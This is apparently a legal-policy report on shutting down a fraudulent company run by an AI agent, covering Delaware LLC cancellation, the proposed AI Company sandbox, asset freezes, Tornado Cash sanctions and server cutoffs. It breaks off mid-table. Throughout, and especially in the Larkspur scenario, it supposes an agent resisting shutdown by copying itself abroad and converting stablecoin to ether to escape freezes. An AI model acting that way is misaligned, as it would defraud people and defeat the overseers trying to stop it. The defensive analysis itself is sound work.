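The Delaware Code requires the attorney general to start quo warranto proceedings against a corporation if it disobeys a writ of mandamus (a court order to perform a legal duty) for 30 days and a party to the mandamus case reports the disobedience. Mandamus enforces specific duties, so most fraud victims couldn't use this route.

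For LLCs, the Delaware Code's *Judicial cancellation of certificate of formation; proceedings* (2026), section 18-112, gives the attorney general a similar power. The Court of Chancery can cancel an LLC's certificate of formation, the document that created it, for "abuse or misuse" of its powers, privileges or existence, but not for non-use. Under the Delaware Code (2021), the court can also appoint trustees or receivers to wind up the cancelled LLC.

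The bill's sponsor, State Senator Bryan Townsend, told Delaware Public Media (2018) that the state previously had no way to cancel an LLC that paid its taxes and filed its paperwork.

### The Backpage case

Delaware first used section 18-112 against four LLCs linked to Backpage, an advertising website notorious for facilitating sex trafficking. Attorney General Matt Denn sued on 19 November 2018, according to the CSE Institute's *Delaware's Attorney General Sues Under New Law to Shut Down LLCs* (2018). WHYY's *Court orders Backpage.com to give up LLC formations in Delaware* reported that Backpage had been able to renew its Delaware registration even after federal prosecutors indicted its executives.

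The companies agreed to a judgment on 11 June 2019, 204 days after the complaint. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Backpage.com to Lose Delaware LLC Formations* (2019), the judgment would cancel their certificates 31 days after the federal criminal case ended. The federal prosecutor in Arizona had asked for the delay so that the criminal cases and related third-party claims could finish first.

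By then, Backpage had stopped operating, pleaded guilty and agreed to forfeit its assets to the federal government. The case confirms that the attorney general can use the power, but it is poor evidence that cancellation can stop a running business. H2O Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), a set of teaching materials, calls revocation a rare remedy for severe and continual crimes.

### When an LLC has no members

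In Bayern's design for a software-run LLC, the founder leaves and nobody replaces them. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, an LLC dissolves when it has no members, unless it gains a new one within 90 days or whatever other period the operating agreement sets.

There are two ways to use the exception. The last member's personal representative, such as an executor, can agree to continue the company and either become a member or name someone else as one. Or a new member can join under a clause in the operating agreement written for this situation. In both cases, the law treats the new member as having joined when the last member left.

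A founder might try to avoid dissolution by setting the period at 500 years, citing the Limited Liability Company Act's policy of giving "the maximum effect" to freedom of contract. But the exception protects only a company that eventually gains a member, so it can't protect one designed never to have another, however long the period. A Delaware court would therefore have good reason to treat Bayern's memberless LLC as dissolved from the day the founder left, although the company could argue that its status remained open until the period ended.

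The argument for memberless companies is stronger in some other states. The Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a template for state laws, dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. The Act also lists the rules that an operating agreement can't change, and the 90-day rule is not on the list. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, the law professor Fagan (2026) infers from this omission that lawmakers didn't mean to make the rule mandatory, so an operating agreement could remove it. New York's statute allows 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides, which Bayern had already cited as coming close to permitting a permanent memberless LLC.

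This reading of the uniform act is reasonable, but it depends heavily on what the drafters left out, and they may never have considered a company meant to run without members. Fagan is also cautious, calling survival beyond 90 days uncertain and companies without human managers probably unlawful.

The dispute matters less when the company is committing fraud. Even on Fagan's reading, an operating agreement can't remove a court's power under the uniform act to dissolve an LLC for illegal conduct. In Delaware, the attorney general can use section 18-112 whether or not the company has members.

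In practice, automatic dissolution may go unnoticed. The dissolution provision doesn't require anyone to tell the state that the last member has gone. An AI agent could keep paying the company's annual tax, and the company would still look normal to its bank and customers.

Delaware's LLC law also doesn't make it easy for an outsider to have such a company wound up. The managers or members normally wind it up themselves. The Court of Chancery can do so at the request of a member, a manager, or a member's personal representative or assignee, but a defrauded customer is none of these. The customer could sue for the lost money, but the statute lets creditors request a receiver only after the LLC's certificate has been canceled. An abandoned company may still have its certificate, so a suit by the attorney general is the clearest way to put someone in charge.

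Until that certificate is cancelled, the dissolution may also be reversible. The last member's personal representative, or someone who has acquired all the ownership interests, can revoke it unless the operating agreement forbids this.

### The proposed Artificial Intelligence Company

The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, contains the rules for the state's proposed Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage. Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) still described the bill as a proposed law in November.

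AICs would operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that lets selected businesses test a product under relaxed rules. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the sandbox would close after 30 months. The Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary chose, would run it. A committee with ten voting members, including the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, would decide who could take part.

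During the sandbox trial, a business would have to own each AIC, because only Delaware entities can apply under the draft's sandbox rules, even though its company rules allow the single member to be a person. The owner must name a human contact. The AIC must also have a registered agent with a staffed Delaware office and more than 50 clients that are not AICs. The registered agent would hold contact details for the owner's human representative and instructions for notifying the AI agent. These requirements would make it much easier to serve an AIC with court papers than it was to serve Ooki DAO.

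Under the draft, an AIC dissolves without a grace period when it has no member. A business stops being a member if it dissolves or enters bankruptcy, so if an LLC that owned an AIC dissolved because its own last member had left, the AIC would dissolve as well.

Section 8005 requires an applicant to describe the emergency measures it could use to "promptly cease any unauthorized activity by the AI agent." The applicant must also swear that it has the "technical and operational ability to terminate" the agent, either at the end of the test or earlier if officials end its participation. The committee then decides whether the applicant's plan for ending the test is good enough, usually within 30 days of the application.

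The section does not require the applicant to demonstrate a shutdown. Someone could honestly swear that they can stop an agent and be wrong, for example because the agent had started copies on another firm's servers. A live test would be better evidence, although it could also miss copies that the applicant didn't know about.

### Two ways to dissolve an AIC

The draft would let the administrator order an AIC to dissolve without first going to court. It would also let creditors and officials ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve one. The table compares these powers with the existing procedure for LLCs.

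| | LLC under section 18-112 | AIC by administrator's order | AIC by court order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | The attorney general | The administrator | A creditor, the Secretary of State or the attorney general |
| Who decides | The Court of Chancery | The administrator | The Court of Chancery |
| Main grounds | Abuse or misuse of the LLC's powers, privileges or existence | Reasonable grounds to suspect a crime, deception, activity outside the approved purpose or harm to the state's interests | Cause, such as unlawful activity, too little capital, activity outside the stated purpose or 30 days without an AI agent |
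| Later challenge | Appeal to a higher court | Appeal to the sandbox committee | Appeal to a higher court |

The June draft gives the administrator broader power than the proposal's backers suggested in July. Their Fortune article, *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), says officials could suspend an AIC, revoke its authorisation and ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve it. It does not mention that the draft also lets the administrator "immediately" suspend or revoke participation and order dissolution. The article may have simplified the draft or described a later version.

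An immediate order could limit the damage from an AI agent that was continually defrauding customers, but it would also give one official a great deal of power. The Secretary of State would chair the committee that hears appeals against the administrator's decisions, and the draft allows no further appeal. This may be acceptable for businesses that volunteer for a temporary trial, but it would be a poor rule for companies in general, given how political some attorneys general's suits to dissolve companies have become.

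The wording of the administrator's power could cause another dispute. The administrator must suspect wrongdoing by the "sandbox participant," which is the AIC's owner, so an owner who knew nothing about an agent's fraud could argue that it had done nothing wrong. The draft would be clearer if it also covered acts by the AIC and its AI agent.

Other provisions would help the state prove wrongdoing in court. The draft presumes that an AI agent intended its acts and any consequences that a reasonable person would have foreseen. It also presumes that the AIC knew whatever the agent could infer from its data and training. The state therefore wouldn't have to prove that software has intentions in the human sense.

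Under the draft, if an AIC has no AI agent, its owner must also run the business and appoint a new agent within 30 days. An owner who shuts down a dangerous agent but wants to keep the AIC would have to replace the agent.

### Winding up an AIC

Once an AIC dissolves, its owner must wind it up, unless the Court of Chancery appoints a receiver for cause. Section 81-602 lets the AIC keep operating for a reasonable time to get the most value from its assets.

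Letting a company keep operating while it winds up makes sense for an ordinary business. A shop may get a better price for its stock if it stays open for a few weeks, and customers may need someone to finish their orders. But an AIC's normal operations depend on the AI agent that the state may be trying to stop. The draft doesn't make clear whether the agent loses its authority when the company dissolves. A court that appointed a receiver could settle this in its order, for example by requiring human approval for every payment and message.

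The draft's rules on claims are closer to Delaware's rules for corporations than to those for LLCs:

| | Known claimants | Other or future claims |
|---|---|---|
| Corporation using the notice procedure | At least 60 days to submit a claim, then 120 days to sue if the corporation rejects it | The court sets aside security for claims likely to arise within 5 years, or up to 10 |
| LLC | No comparable notice deadline in the winding-up rules | The company must provide for claims likely to arise within 10 years |
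| AIC under the draft | At least 120 days to submit a claim, then 90 days to sue if the AIC rejects it | Up to 3 years after a published notice |

The three-year period for AIC claims fits poorly with the draft's rules on records. An AIC's agent must document every action it takes, and the owner must keep the business's records, including the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after leaving the sandbox. A customer who discovered a loss in the third year could still sue, but the owner might have lawfully deleted the logs that would prove the claim.

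After winding up, the owner or receiver files a certificate of cancellation with the AIC's name, the date its formation papers took effect, and a statement that the AIC is cancelled, but nobody has to certify that the AI agent has stopped running.

### What happens to the agent

The draft requires owners to be able to terminate their agents, but no clause expressly orders them to do so after dissolution. An owner must "cease offering an innovation," meaning the product under test, yet an agent could keep running after it stops serving customers.

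It also does not require anyone to confirm that the agent has stopped. The administrator can demand records, which would show what the owner had logged, but an inspector would need information from the firms that hosted the software to check whether it was still running. The sandbox committee could use its rule-making power to require an inspection.

What happens to the agent's passwords and keys is also unclear. A receiver has authority over the company's property, but the draft doesn't require the owner to deposit credentials with anyone beforehand. If only the software holds the key to a crypto wallet, an order to hand it over may achieve nothing.

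The draft also does not require anyone to delete copies of the agent, and its winding-up rules could even help preserve one. If the AIC owns its agent's software, that software may be its most valuable asset, and a receiver trying to pay creditors would have a reason to sell it. If the software remained after the AIC had paid its creditors, it could go to the owner, who could use the agent in another company even though the AIC had been correctly dissolved.

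Fagan has proposed a different rule for software whose owner nobody can trace. If the software runs on a large cloud firm's servers, ownership would go to the first person who gained decrypted access and took custody of it. A government or charity could offer a bounty if the software wouldn't otherwise be worth capturing. This would put someone in charge of an abandoned agent, but the new owner could keep it running. An authority that wanted to end the agent would have to make the bounty depend on shutting it down.

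### The case for the AIC and the doubts about it

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents can already run companies and that a ban would probably fail. They expect that, without a supervised legal form in the United States, the activity would move abroad or onto anonymous systems beyond the reach of courts. An AIC would give victims an identifiable company to sue and officials a record of what its agent had done. Both writers have a stake in the project. Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the public-private partnership behind it, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.

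The argument for AICs is fairly convincing for businesses that join. An AIC would have a known owner, a human contact, some cash and a log of its agent's actions, all of which would help a receiver. But joining is voluntary, and someone planning a fraud could still form an ordinary LLC. The trial would mostly involve owners willing to explain their plans to a committee, so it would produce little evidence about agents whose owners hide.

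Under the draft, an AIC's owner would not be liable for the company's debts merely for owning it. The owner would also be protected from claims that the AIC had acted as the owner's agent or instrument, as long as the AIC had adequate capital at the time. An owner would lose protection by using the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or by allowing business that the owner should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. The draft defines "willful" to include violations that the owner should have recognised.

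The amount this would leave for victims is unclear because the Secretary of State would set the minimum capital later. If the minimum were $100,000 and an AI agent caused $1 million in losses through no fault of the owner, then under the liability shield, victims could apparently collect only what the AIC had. But another clause requires the owner to add money whenever the AIC has too little capital, and creditors can enforce that duty. A $1 million liability would leave the AIC far short, so the owner might have to cover most of it. The draft doesn't explain how these clauses fit together.

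Whether owners had to cover the losses would affect how closely they watched their agents. An owner who had to cover them would have a strong reason to shut down a malfunctioning agent quickly, while one who could lose only the original $100,000 would have less reason to, especially if the agent was still making money.

Quinn also raises a major question about transparency. Under the draft, records that businesses give sandbox officials would be exempt from public records requests. The committee would have to publish a final report, but interim reports would be optional, so the public might not learn promptly that an agent had resisted shutdown or that an owner had failed to stop one.

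On 26 October 2026, James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, requesting documents about the proposal, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Delaware does not appear to have published a reply. The proposal includes a new tax, so it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each chamber of the state legislature.

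### Larkspur LLC from petition to cancellation

The AIC rules would not apply to Larkspur, an invented company that is an ordinary Delaware LLC. The attorney general could sue under section 18-112, arguing that Larkspur misuses its existence as a company by sending fraudulent invoices. The estimated timetable below assumes strong evidence of fraud, a court willing to act urgently and nobody defending the case.

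| Time after filing | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The attorney general sues, serves the registered agent and asks for a temporary receiver |
| Days 1–7 | The court appoints the receiver and orders Larkspur to stop sending invoices |
| Days 2–14 | The receiver takes over the accounts that it can find |
| Weeks 3–4 | The deadline to answer the suit passes |
| Months 2–4 | The court enters a default judgment and orders winding up |
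| Months 4–9 | The receiver contacts victims, checks their claims and pays what it can |
| Months 9–12 | The receiver reports to the court, and the cancellation takes effect |

The first week matters most. If the case took as long as Backpage's and the court appointed no temporary receiver, the AI agent could keep working for 204 days. Its servers would cost about $13,400 over that time, so Larkspur would still have more than $86,000 even if it collected nothing.

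Section 18-112 provides for receivers when the court cancels an LLC's certificate, so it is not an obvious basis for appointing one in the first week. The attorney general would probably have to rely on the Court of Chancery's general equitable powers and show that waiting for judgment would let the fraud continue or the money disappear. A British court has a clearer power to appoint a provisional liquidator at this stage.

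The court should cancel the certificate last, because a foreign cloud firm might question instructions given on behalf of a customer that no longer exists, even though Delaware law also gives receivers powers after cancellation. The Backpage judgment is a precedent for delaying cancellation until other business is finished.

On the first day, the receiver would need:

- a certified court order covering Larkspur's money, accounts, software and data, which also forbids anyone with notice from helping to move them
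- Larkspur's bank account number and a contact in the bank's legal department
- control of the company's email account and web domain, since other firms send password resets there
- the names of its cloud firms and AI model supplier, along with any known account numbers and API keys
- its wallet addresses, and the secret keys if anyone has them
- a technician who can copy the logs and the agent's stored instructions before shutting it down
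- the member's last known contact details, and those of any executor or relative

It would be safer for the receiver to contact the bank and the email provider at the same time, then secure the cloud accounts and copy the evidence, before writing to Larkspur's usual email address. The AI agent probably reads that inbox and might respond by moving money or starting another copy of itself. If copying the evidence would take hours, the receiver could first block the agent's payments and outgoing email.

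Bank statements may show the two cloud firms that Larkspur pays each month, but not the third firm, which is abroad and holds the backup, if the agent paid it in crypto. The agent's logs might identify that firm, which is another reason to copy them before the servers go offline.

Cost could also be a serious obstacle. If the receiver's team worked 60 hours at $400 an hour, its fees would be $24,000. If only the $30,000 in the bank were available, the victims would share the remaining $6,000. Recovering the $50,000 in stablecoin would raise that to $56,000, before any extra legal costs. Private receivers may not want such small cases unless the state guarantees their fees.

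The court could cancel Larkspur's certificate even if nobody had found the backup abroad. Before cancelling it, the court could require the receiver to list every copy of the agent found in the investigation, explain how each one stopped, and name any hosting firm that had not replied.

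## Freezing bank accounts, stablecoins and crypto wallets

An authority can freeze an AI agent's bank balance and stablecoins through the firms that can block the agent's payments. For ether in a self-held wallet, the authority must obtain the private key, wait for the ether to reach a firm that obeys court orders, or discourage people from dealing with the wallet.

| Asset | Who can stop a payment | What an authority needs |
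|---|---|---|
| Money in a bank | The bank | A court order, or the bank's own decision |
| Stablecoin in a self-held wallet | The issuer | The wallet's address and the issuer's cooperation |
| Ether in an exchange account | The exchange | A court order, or the exchange's own decision |
| Ether in a self-held wallet | Nobody | The secret key |

### Bank accounts

A court can freeze a bank account long before it decides a case by issuing a restraining order that makes the bank hold the money. Federal forfeiture law, which lets the government take the proceeds of crime, allows a judge to issue the order without warning the account's owner if a warning would put the money at risk. An order issued without warning lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it.

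A seizure warrant goes further than a freeze because it requires the bank to hand the money to the government. Prosecutors must show probable cause, as they would for a search warrant, and the owner usually finds out afterwards. If prosecutors act within a year of the crime, they don't have to trace particular dollars to it, so mixing stolen money with legitimate income in the same account gives little protection.

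Anyone who wants the money back must file a sworn claim. Software can't swear an oath, so an AI-run company would need a human to swear to its claim. If nobody claimed the $30,000 in Larkspur's account, the government could normally keep it without a trial and use it to repay the victims.

Victims usually have a harder time freezing assets than government agencies do. In *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal courts can't freeze a defendant's assets before judgment just to secure an ordinary claim for damages. Some state courts let creditors attach property before judgment, and courts can also freeze assets for some fraud claims.

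A bank can also act without an order, because account agreements typically let it refuse payments or close an account at short notice. But a bank that closes an account normally sends the customer the remaining balance, so Larkspur would keep its $30,000. The agent would need another account to receive the money, which might delay it.

### How an issuer freezes a stablecoin

A stablecoin exists as a smart contract, a blockchain program that records how many tokens each address holds. An address works like a public account number. The two largest stablecoins are USDT, issued by Tether, and USDC, issued by Circle. *CeFi vs. DeFi* (2021) explains that each contract contains a blacklist. Once the issuer adds an address, the contract rejects transfers from it, although a blacklisted address could still receive USDT.

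A stablecoin issuer can freeze tokens without the holder's key or permission. Circle reserves the right in its terms to freeze USDC at "Blocked Addresses," according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026). Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements to someone else. It has done this to recover tokens that people sent to the wrong address, and it could use the same method to return money to fraud victims.

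Issuers often freeze tokens without a public order. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*, studied 2,113 frozen Ethereum addresses that had held USDT or USDC. Only 41 were on the US sanctions list, and the researchers could link another 139 to public court cases. Some of the other freezes may have followed sealed orders or confidential police requests. Even so, a state attorney general with good evidence of fraud might get a freeze by asking the issuer.

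Freezing is harder when tokens sit in a shared pool, a smart contract that holds many people's tokens. The issuer can blacklist the pool's address, but that also freezes the tokens of people who have done nothing wrong.

### What the GENIUS Act requires

Under the U.S. Congress's *GENIUS Act* (2025), a company will be allowed to issue payment stablecoins in the United States only if it has the technology to carry out any "lawful order" to seize, freeze, destroy or block its tokens, and obeys such orders. The order must identify the tokens or accounts with "reasonable particularity" and be open to review or appeal. American exchanges and similar firms will be allowed to offer a foreign company's stablecoin only if that company can and will obey such orders too. This affects Tether, which has its headquarters in El Salvador.

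The Act's definition of a lawful order covers orders issued "under Federal law" by a court or an authorised federal agency, so an order from Delaware's Court of Chancery under Delaware company law may not qualify. The Act separately requires issuers to be able to block transactions that break state law, but that is not a duty to obey a state judge. A Delaware official might therefore need to work with federal prosecutors or rely on the issuer's goodwill.

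A lawful order must also be "final." An issuer could argue that a temporary freeze at the start of a case isn't final, but that argument looks weak because the definition also lists writs and other legal process, which are often issued early. Courts have not yet had to settle either point, since the Act takes effect only on 18 January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026).

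The Act exempts some transactions through self-held wallets from its limits on who may issue and sell stablecoins. That exemption doesn't protect tokens in those wallets from a freeze, because the duty to obey lawful orders is in a different section.

The detailed rules on blocking are also not final. In April 2026, two Treasury offices, FinCEN and the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US sanctions, proposed them in *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026), issuers would have to be able to block unlawful transfers on the secondary market, where tokens pass between people who may have no account with the issuer. An AI agent that received stablecoins from a customer would usually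 have no such account. Issuers would have 12 months to comply after a final rule.

### How much issuers have frozen, and how fast

| Freezes | Tether | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| On Ethereum, November 2017 to August 2025 | $1.41 billion | $108 million |
| Wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company, January 2026 | $182 million | – |
| After the Binance theft, October 2026 | More than $1.5 billion | $823 million |

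These freezes total at least $3.1 billion for Tether and $930 million for Circle. The full amounts must be higher, because the first row covers only one blockchain and the other two rows each cover a single event.

Stablecoin issuers can act quickly in an emergency. *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Tether and Circle froze more than $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm on 29 October 2026 about a theft from Binance, a large crypto exchange. *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026) gives separate figures for the two companies.

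By 5 November, issuers and one blockchain's emergency council had frozen about 44 percent of the $6.43 billion stolen. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) attributes the estimate to Elliptic, a firm that traces crypto. About $3.6 billion remained unfrozen, even though the response was one of the fastest on record and the whole industry was watching. A request to freeze a $50,000 wallet is unlikely to get the same attention.

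Ordinary freezes have been slower. A USDT freeze takes at least two steps. One authorised signer submits it to the blockchain, and others must approve it before it takes effect, so the tokens can still move in between. Wu and colleagues found 116 episodes in which money left a wallet during this gap, totalling $73.7 million, with a median delay of 5.3 hours. The typical delay may be shorter, because a longer gap gives the target more time to move money and is therefore more likely to appear in this sample. Circle avoids this delay by freezing an address in a single step.

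A freeze is also an ordinary blockchain transaction and can fail like any other. Eight of Tether's freezes failed between October 2021 and February 2024 because the company had not allowed enough for processing fees. In another case, the network took more than three hours to process a freeze. The target sent $100,000 out of the wallet 22 minutes after Tether submitted it, in a transfer that went through in seconds.

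At least 7.3 percent of the frozen USDT addresses and 18.7 percent of the USDC addresses were already empty when they were frozen. Wu and colleagues found only nine cases in which USDT left during the last four minutes before a freeze. Far more money, about $1.55 billion, left roughly one to 88 days before. They count these earlier transfers as evasion, but they infer the motive from timing and amounts, and some were probably normal payments.

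If an AI agent checks its accounts every few minutes, keeping the freeze request secret may matter more than speeding up the last step, because a bank payment that suddenly fails could give the agent hours of warning.

### Ether and other coins in self-held wallets

Because ether has no issuer, a court would have to direct its order at the operators of the computers that run Ethereum. It could order one operator to ignore a wallet, but thousands of others in many countries could still process the wallet's transfers.

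On some networks, someone can intervene. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a Security Council with emergency powers. After the Binance theft, the council moved stolen assets without the thieves' key, according to Basis Desk. An investigator should therefore check which network holds an agent's coins before assuming that nobody can reach them.

The surest way to seize funds on Ethereum itself is to get the wallet's private key. A person can memorise a key or hide it on paper, but an agent that makes its own payments must keep its key where its software can use it, often on a rented server. Investigators who search that server may find the key. In February 2022, the US Justice Department announced that it had seized about 94,000 bitcoin stolen from the exchange Bitfinex after finding the keys in a suspect's online account.

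Obtaining a copy of a wallet's private key doesn't freeze the coins, because every other copy still works. Investigators have to transfer the coins to their own wallet immediately, before the agent can move them. They also need to search the server without alerting the agent, which is difficult if the hosting firm has to take the server offline first.

If investigators cannot get the key, they can follow the coins on the public ledger and wait for them to reach an exchange, which can freeze them as a bank would. EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026) reports that Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, another tracing firm, said further recovery after the Binance theft depended on finding the funds at exchanges in time.

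It is unclear how often coins pass through such an exchange. Wu and colleagues traced $4.05 billion that left wallets before a freeze. About 8 percent went to exchanges that check their customers' identities, and 88 percent went to addresses that the researchers couldn't classify. Waiting for coins to reach an exchange also fails if the agent never needs dollars, for example because its hosting firm accepts ether.

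Sanctions are the remaining option. When OFAC lists a wallet, Americans generally may not deal with it, and exchanges elsewhere often refuse to deal with it too. But according to FinCEN and OFAC, the main sanctions law covers threats that come largely from abroad and property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. That law would be a poor fit for Larkspur if the company's missing owner is American.

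### Tornado Cash

The US government's attempt to sanction Tornado Cash is the best test so far of using the law against software that no operator can change. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a set of smart contracts that hides who paid whom. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 or 100 ether, in a shared pool and keeps a secret code. The user can later withdraw the same amount to a new address by proving that they know the code for one of the deposits, without revealing which one. A pool with more users hides each of them better.

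In 2020, the developers of Tornado Cash permanently gave up the power to change its main pools. On 8 August 2022, OFAC put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list and said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019. Dealing with it became illegal for Americans, but its smart contracts kept running.

#### How much its use fell

Three studies measured the effect, and all found a steep drop. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, estimated that transactions on Ethereum fell by about 72 percent. Daily deposits fell by about 83 percent in the first two months, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022). Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, found that activity fell by more than 90 percent within a month on each of the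 three blockchains they studied.

The fall came from decisions by people and companies. Major wallet apps blocked Tornado Cash's website or displayed warnings, and some of the services that pass transactions to the network stopped handling Tornado Cash transactions. Ethermine, which had processed more of them than any other miner, stopped after the announcement. Cristodaro and colleagues also think the damage to the mixer's reputation kept new users away.

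But people who wanted to use the mixer still could. Between 9 August and 1 October 2022, 487 addresses deposited ether worth about $62.6 million, and only 75 of them had deposited before. In March 2024, Elliptic reported that the Lazarus Group, the North Korean hackers whose money laundering had helped prompt the sanctions, was using it again. The number of transactions doesn't measure how much crime the sanctions prevented, since cautious and law-abiding users were probably the first to leave.

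Researchers disagree about how much money stayed in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues found that deposits held on Ethereum recovered to above their earlier level in every pool except the largest. Cristodaro and colleagues report that balances fell by more than two-thirds in 18 months and kept falling in 2025. But their counts of deposits and withdrawals imply that the Ethereum pools still held about 148,000 ether in June 2025, compared with a little over 200,000 before the sanctions. The drop in the number of users is therefore much better established than a lasting drop in the money held.

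Ethereum never stopped processing Tornado Cash transactions. It adds transactions to its ledger in batches called blocks, which specialist firms called builders usually assemble. A user needs only one willing builder, and the delays researchers measured were only seconds long. The share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions generally rose after the sanctions. Some large builders began to exclude these transactions after a court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, and two builders then produced more than half of the blocks that still included them. Brownworth and colleagues see this as a weakness in the network's resistance to censorship.

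#### Van Loon v. Treasury and the delisting

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury in September 2022. They lost in the district court in August 2023, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* on 26 November 2024. The sanctions law lets the government block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest, and the court reasoned that property is something a person can own and keep others from using. Nobody, including the developers, could keep anyone from using Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts, so the contracts were not property and OFAC could not block them. The court left it to Congress to update the law.

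The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. The following month, a judge in Texas ruled that the listing had been unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. Cristodaro and colleagues found no real recovery in the mixer's use on any of the three blockchains by June 2025, although three months is a short time to win back users who had been gone for more than two years.

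*Van Loon* would give most AI agents little protection. The ruling covers code that nobody can control, whereas an AI agent runs on computers that somebody owns and can switch off. An LLC can own the agent's software and its coins, and the court did not question the government's power to block property that has an owner. An agent with no company would be a harder case, because a court would first have to decide who owned its wallet.

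#### The developers

Prosecutors charged the developers of the Tornado Cash smart contracts because the contracts themselves could not be tried. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed. US prosecutors charged Roman Storm and Roman Semenov in August 2023, and Semenov has not stood trial.

On 6 August 2025, a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. It deadlocked on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions, so prosecutors could retry them. In September 2025, Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

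These cases may deter other developers, but a conviction can't stop the contracts, because the defendants no longer have any power over them. Similarly, convicting a founder who had handed a company to an AI agent and kept no password or key wouldn't stop the agent. If the founder had kept a way to shut the agent down, the threat of prison would be much more useful.

Sanctions would affect an AI agent mainly by deterring the hosting firms, exchanges and customers it deals with, since the threat of prison or a damaged reputation wouldn't deter the software itself. Tornado Cash could keep operating without them because its contracts have no monthly bills. An AI agent has to keep paying for computing, so it could be harmed more if firms refused its money.

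### Wallets made for AI agents

Companies now sell wallets designed for AI agents, and many of these are easier to freeze than an ordinary self-held wallet. Coinbase, a US exchange, launched Agentic Wallets in February 2026. According to its announcement, Coinbase keeps the secret key on protected servers and never exposes it to the agent. When the agent requests a payment, the system signs it if it is within the user's spending limits. Coinbase also screens payments and blocks those that look high-risk.

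With this design, Coinbase can suspend a wallet by refusing to sign its payments, because its servers have to produce each signature even if its staff can't read the key. A court order to Coinbase could then work much like an order to a bank, unless the user had exported a copy of the key. Anyone with that copy could sign payments elsewhere.

Other wallet software stores the key on the user's computer or on the server where the agent runs. The firm that wrote the software can withdraw updates and support, but it can't stop a payment. The GENIUS Act partly reflects this difference, since its definition of a digital asset service provider includes firms that hold other people's crypto but not those that only develop software for self-held wallets.

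An authority should therefore ask who produces the signatures, since product names and marketing terms such as "non-custodial" may not make this clear. A fraudulent operator would have good reason to avoid a wallet that a US company can suspend. Agents whose owners stopped paying attention are more likely to use such a wallet, because it is convenient and keeps the key away from software that might leak it.

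### Freezing Larkspur's money

If the bank and the stablecoin issuer both act in time, they freeze Larkspur's $30,000 in the bank and $50,000 in stablecoin, or $80,000 of its $100,000. The remaining $20,000 in ether would pay for ten months of servers if ether's price holds and Larkspur receives no new income.

The result depends heavily on whether the agent exchanges its stablecoin for ether before the freeze. The table ignores trading fees.

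| What happens | Amount frozen | Amount left | Months of servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The freeze comes first | $80,000 | $20,000 | 10 |
| The agent converts half of the stablecoin first | $55,000 | $45,000 | 22.5 |
| The agent converts all of it first | $30,000 | $70,000 | 35 |
| The agent converts all of it, then ether loses half its value | $30,000 | $35,000 | 17.5 |
| The freeze comes first, and a provider that signs for the ether wallet also suspends it | $100,000 | $0 | 0 |

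Converting the whole stablecoin balance would give the agent another 25 months. Sending the tokens to a new address would help it less, because the issuer could trace them on the public ledger and freeze them at that address.

Holding ether also exposes the agent to falls in its price. Ether was down 7.8 percent on 5 November 2026, according to Basis Desk, and a fall of that size would cut the ten months to just over nine. New income would matter far more, because one $2,000 invoice a month, paid into a wallet that nobody can freeze, would cover the servers indefinitely.

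The receiver should therefore contact the stablecoin issuer early, at the same time as the bank. If the issuer acted 5.3 hours after the bank, a failed payment could alert the agent while it could still move $50,000. The receiver should also warn Larkspur's customers not to pay into any new account or wallet, since the agent could put different payment details on its next invoice.

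## Cutting off servers, model access and copies

An AI agent stops when it loses the computers it runs on or the AI model that chooses its actions. If it rents both from firms that an authority can reach, those firms can cut it off within hours, long before its money runs out. Copies are harder to stop because nobody can shut down a copy they don't know about. If the agent uses an open-weight model, no company can switch that model off, since anyone with suitable hardware can download its files and run it.

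### What an agent needs to run

An agent works in a loop. Its program sends the model a description of the situation, and the model returns the next action. The program carries out that action, records the result and starts again. The times below are rough estimates for a firm that is willing to act and is in the same country.

| What the agent needs | Who controls it | What can withdraw it | Likely speed |
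|---|---|---|---|
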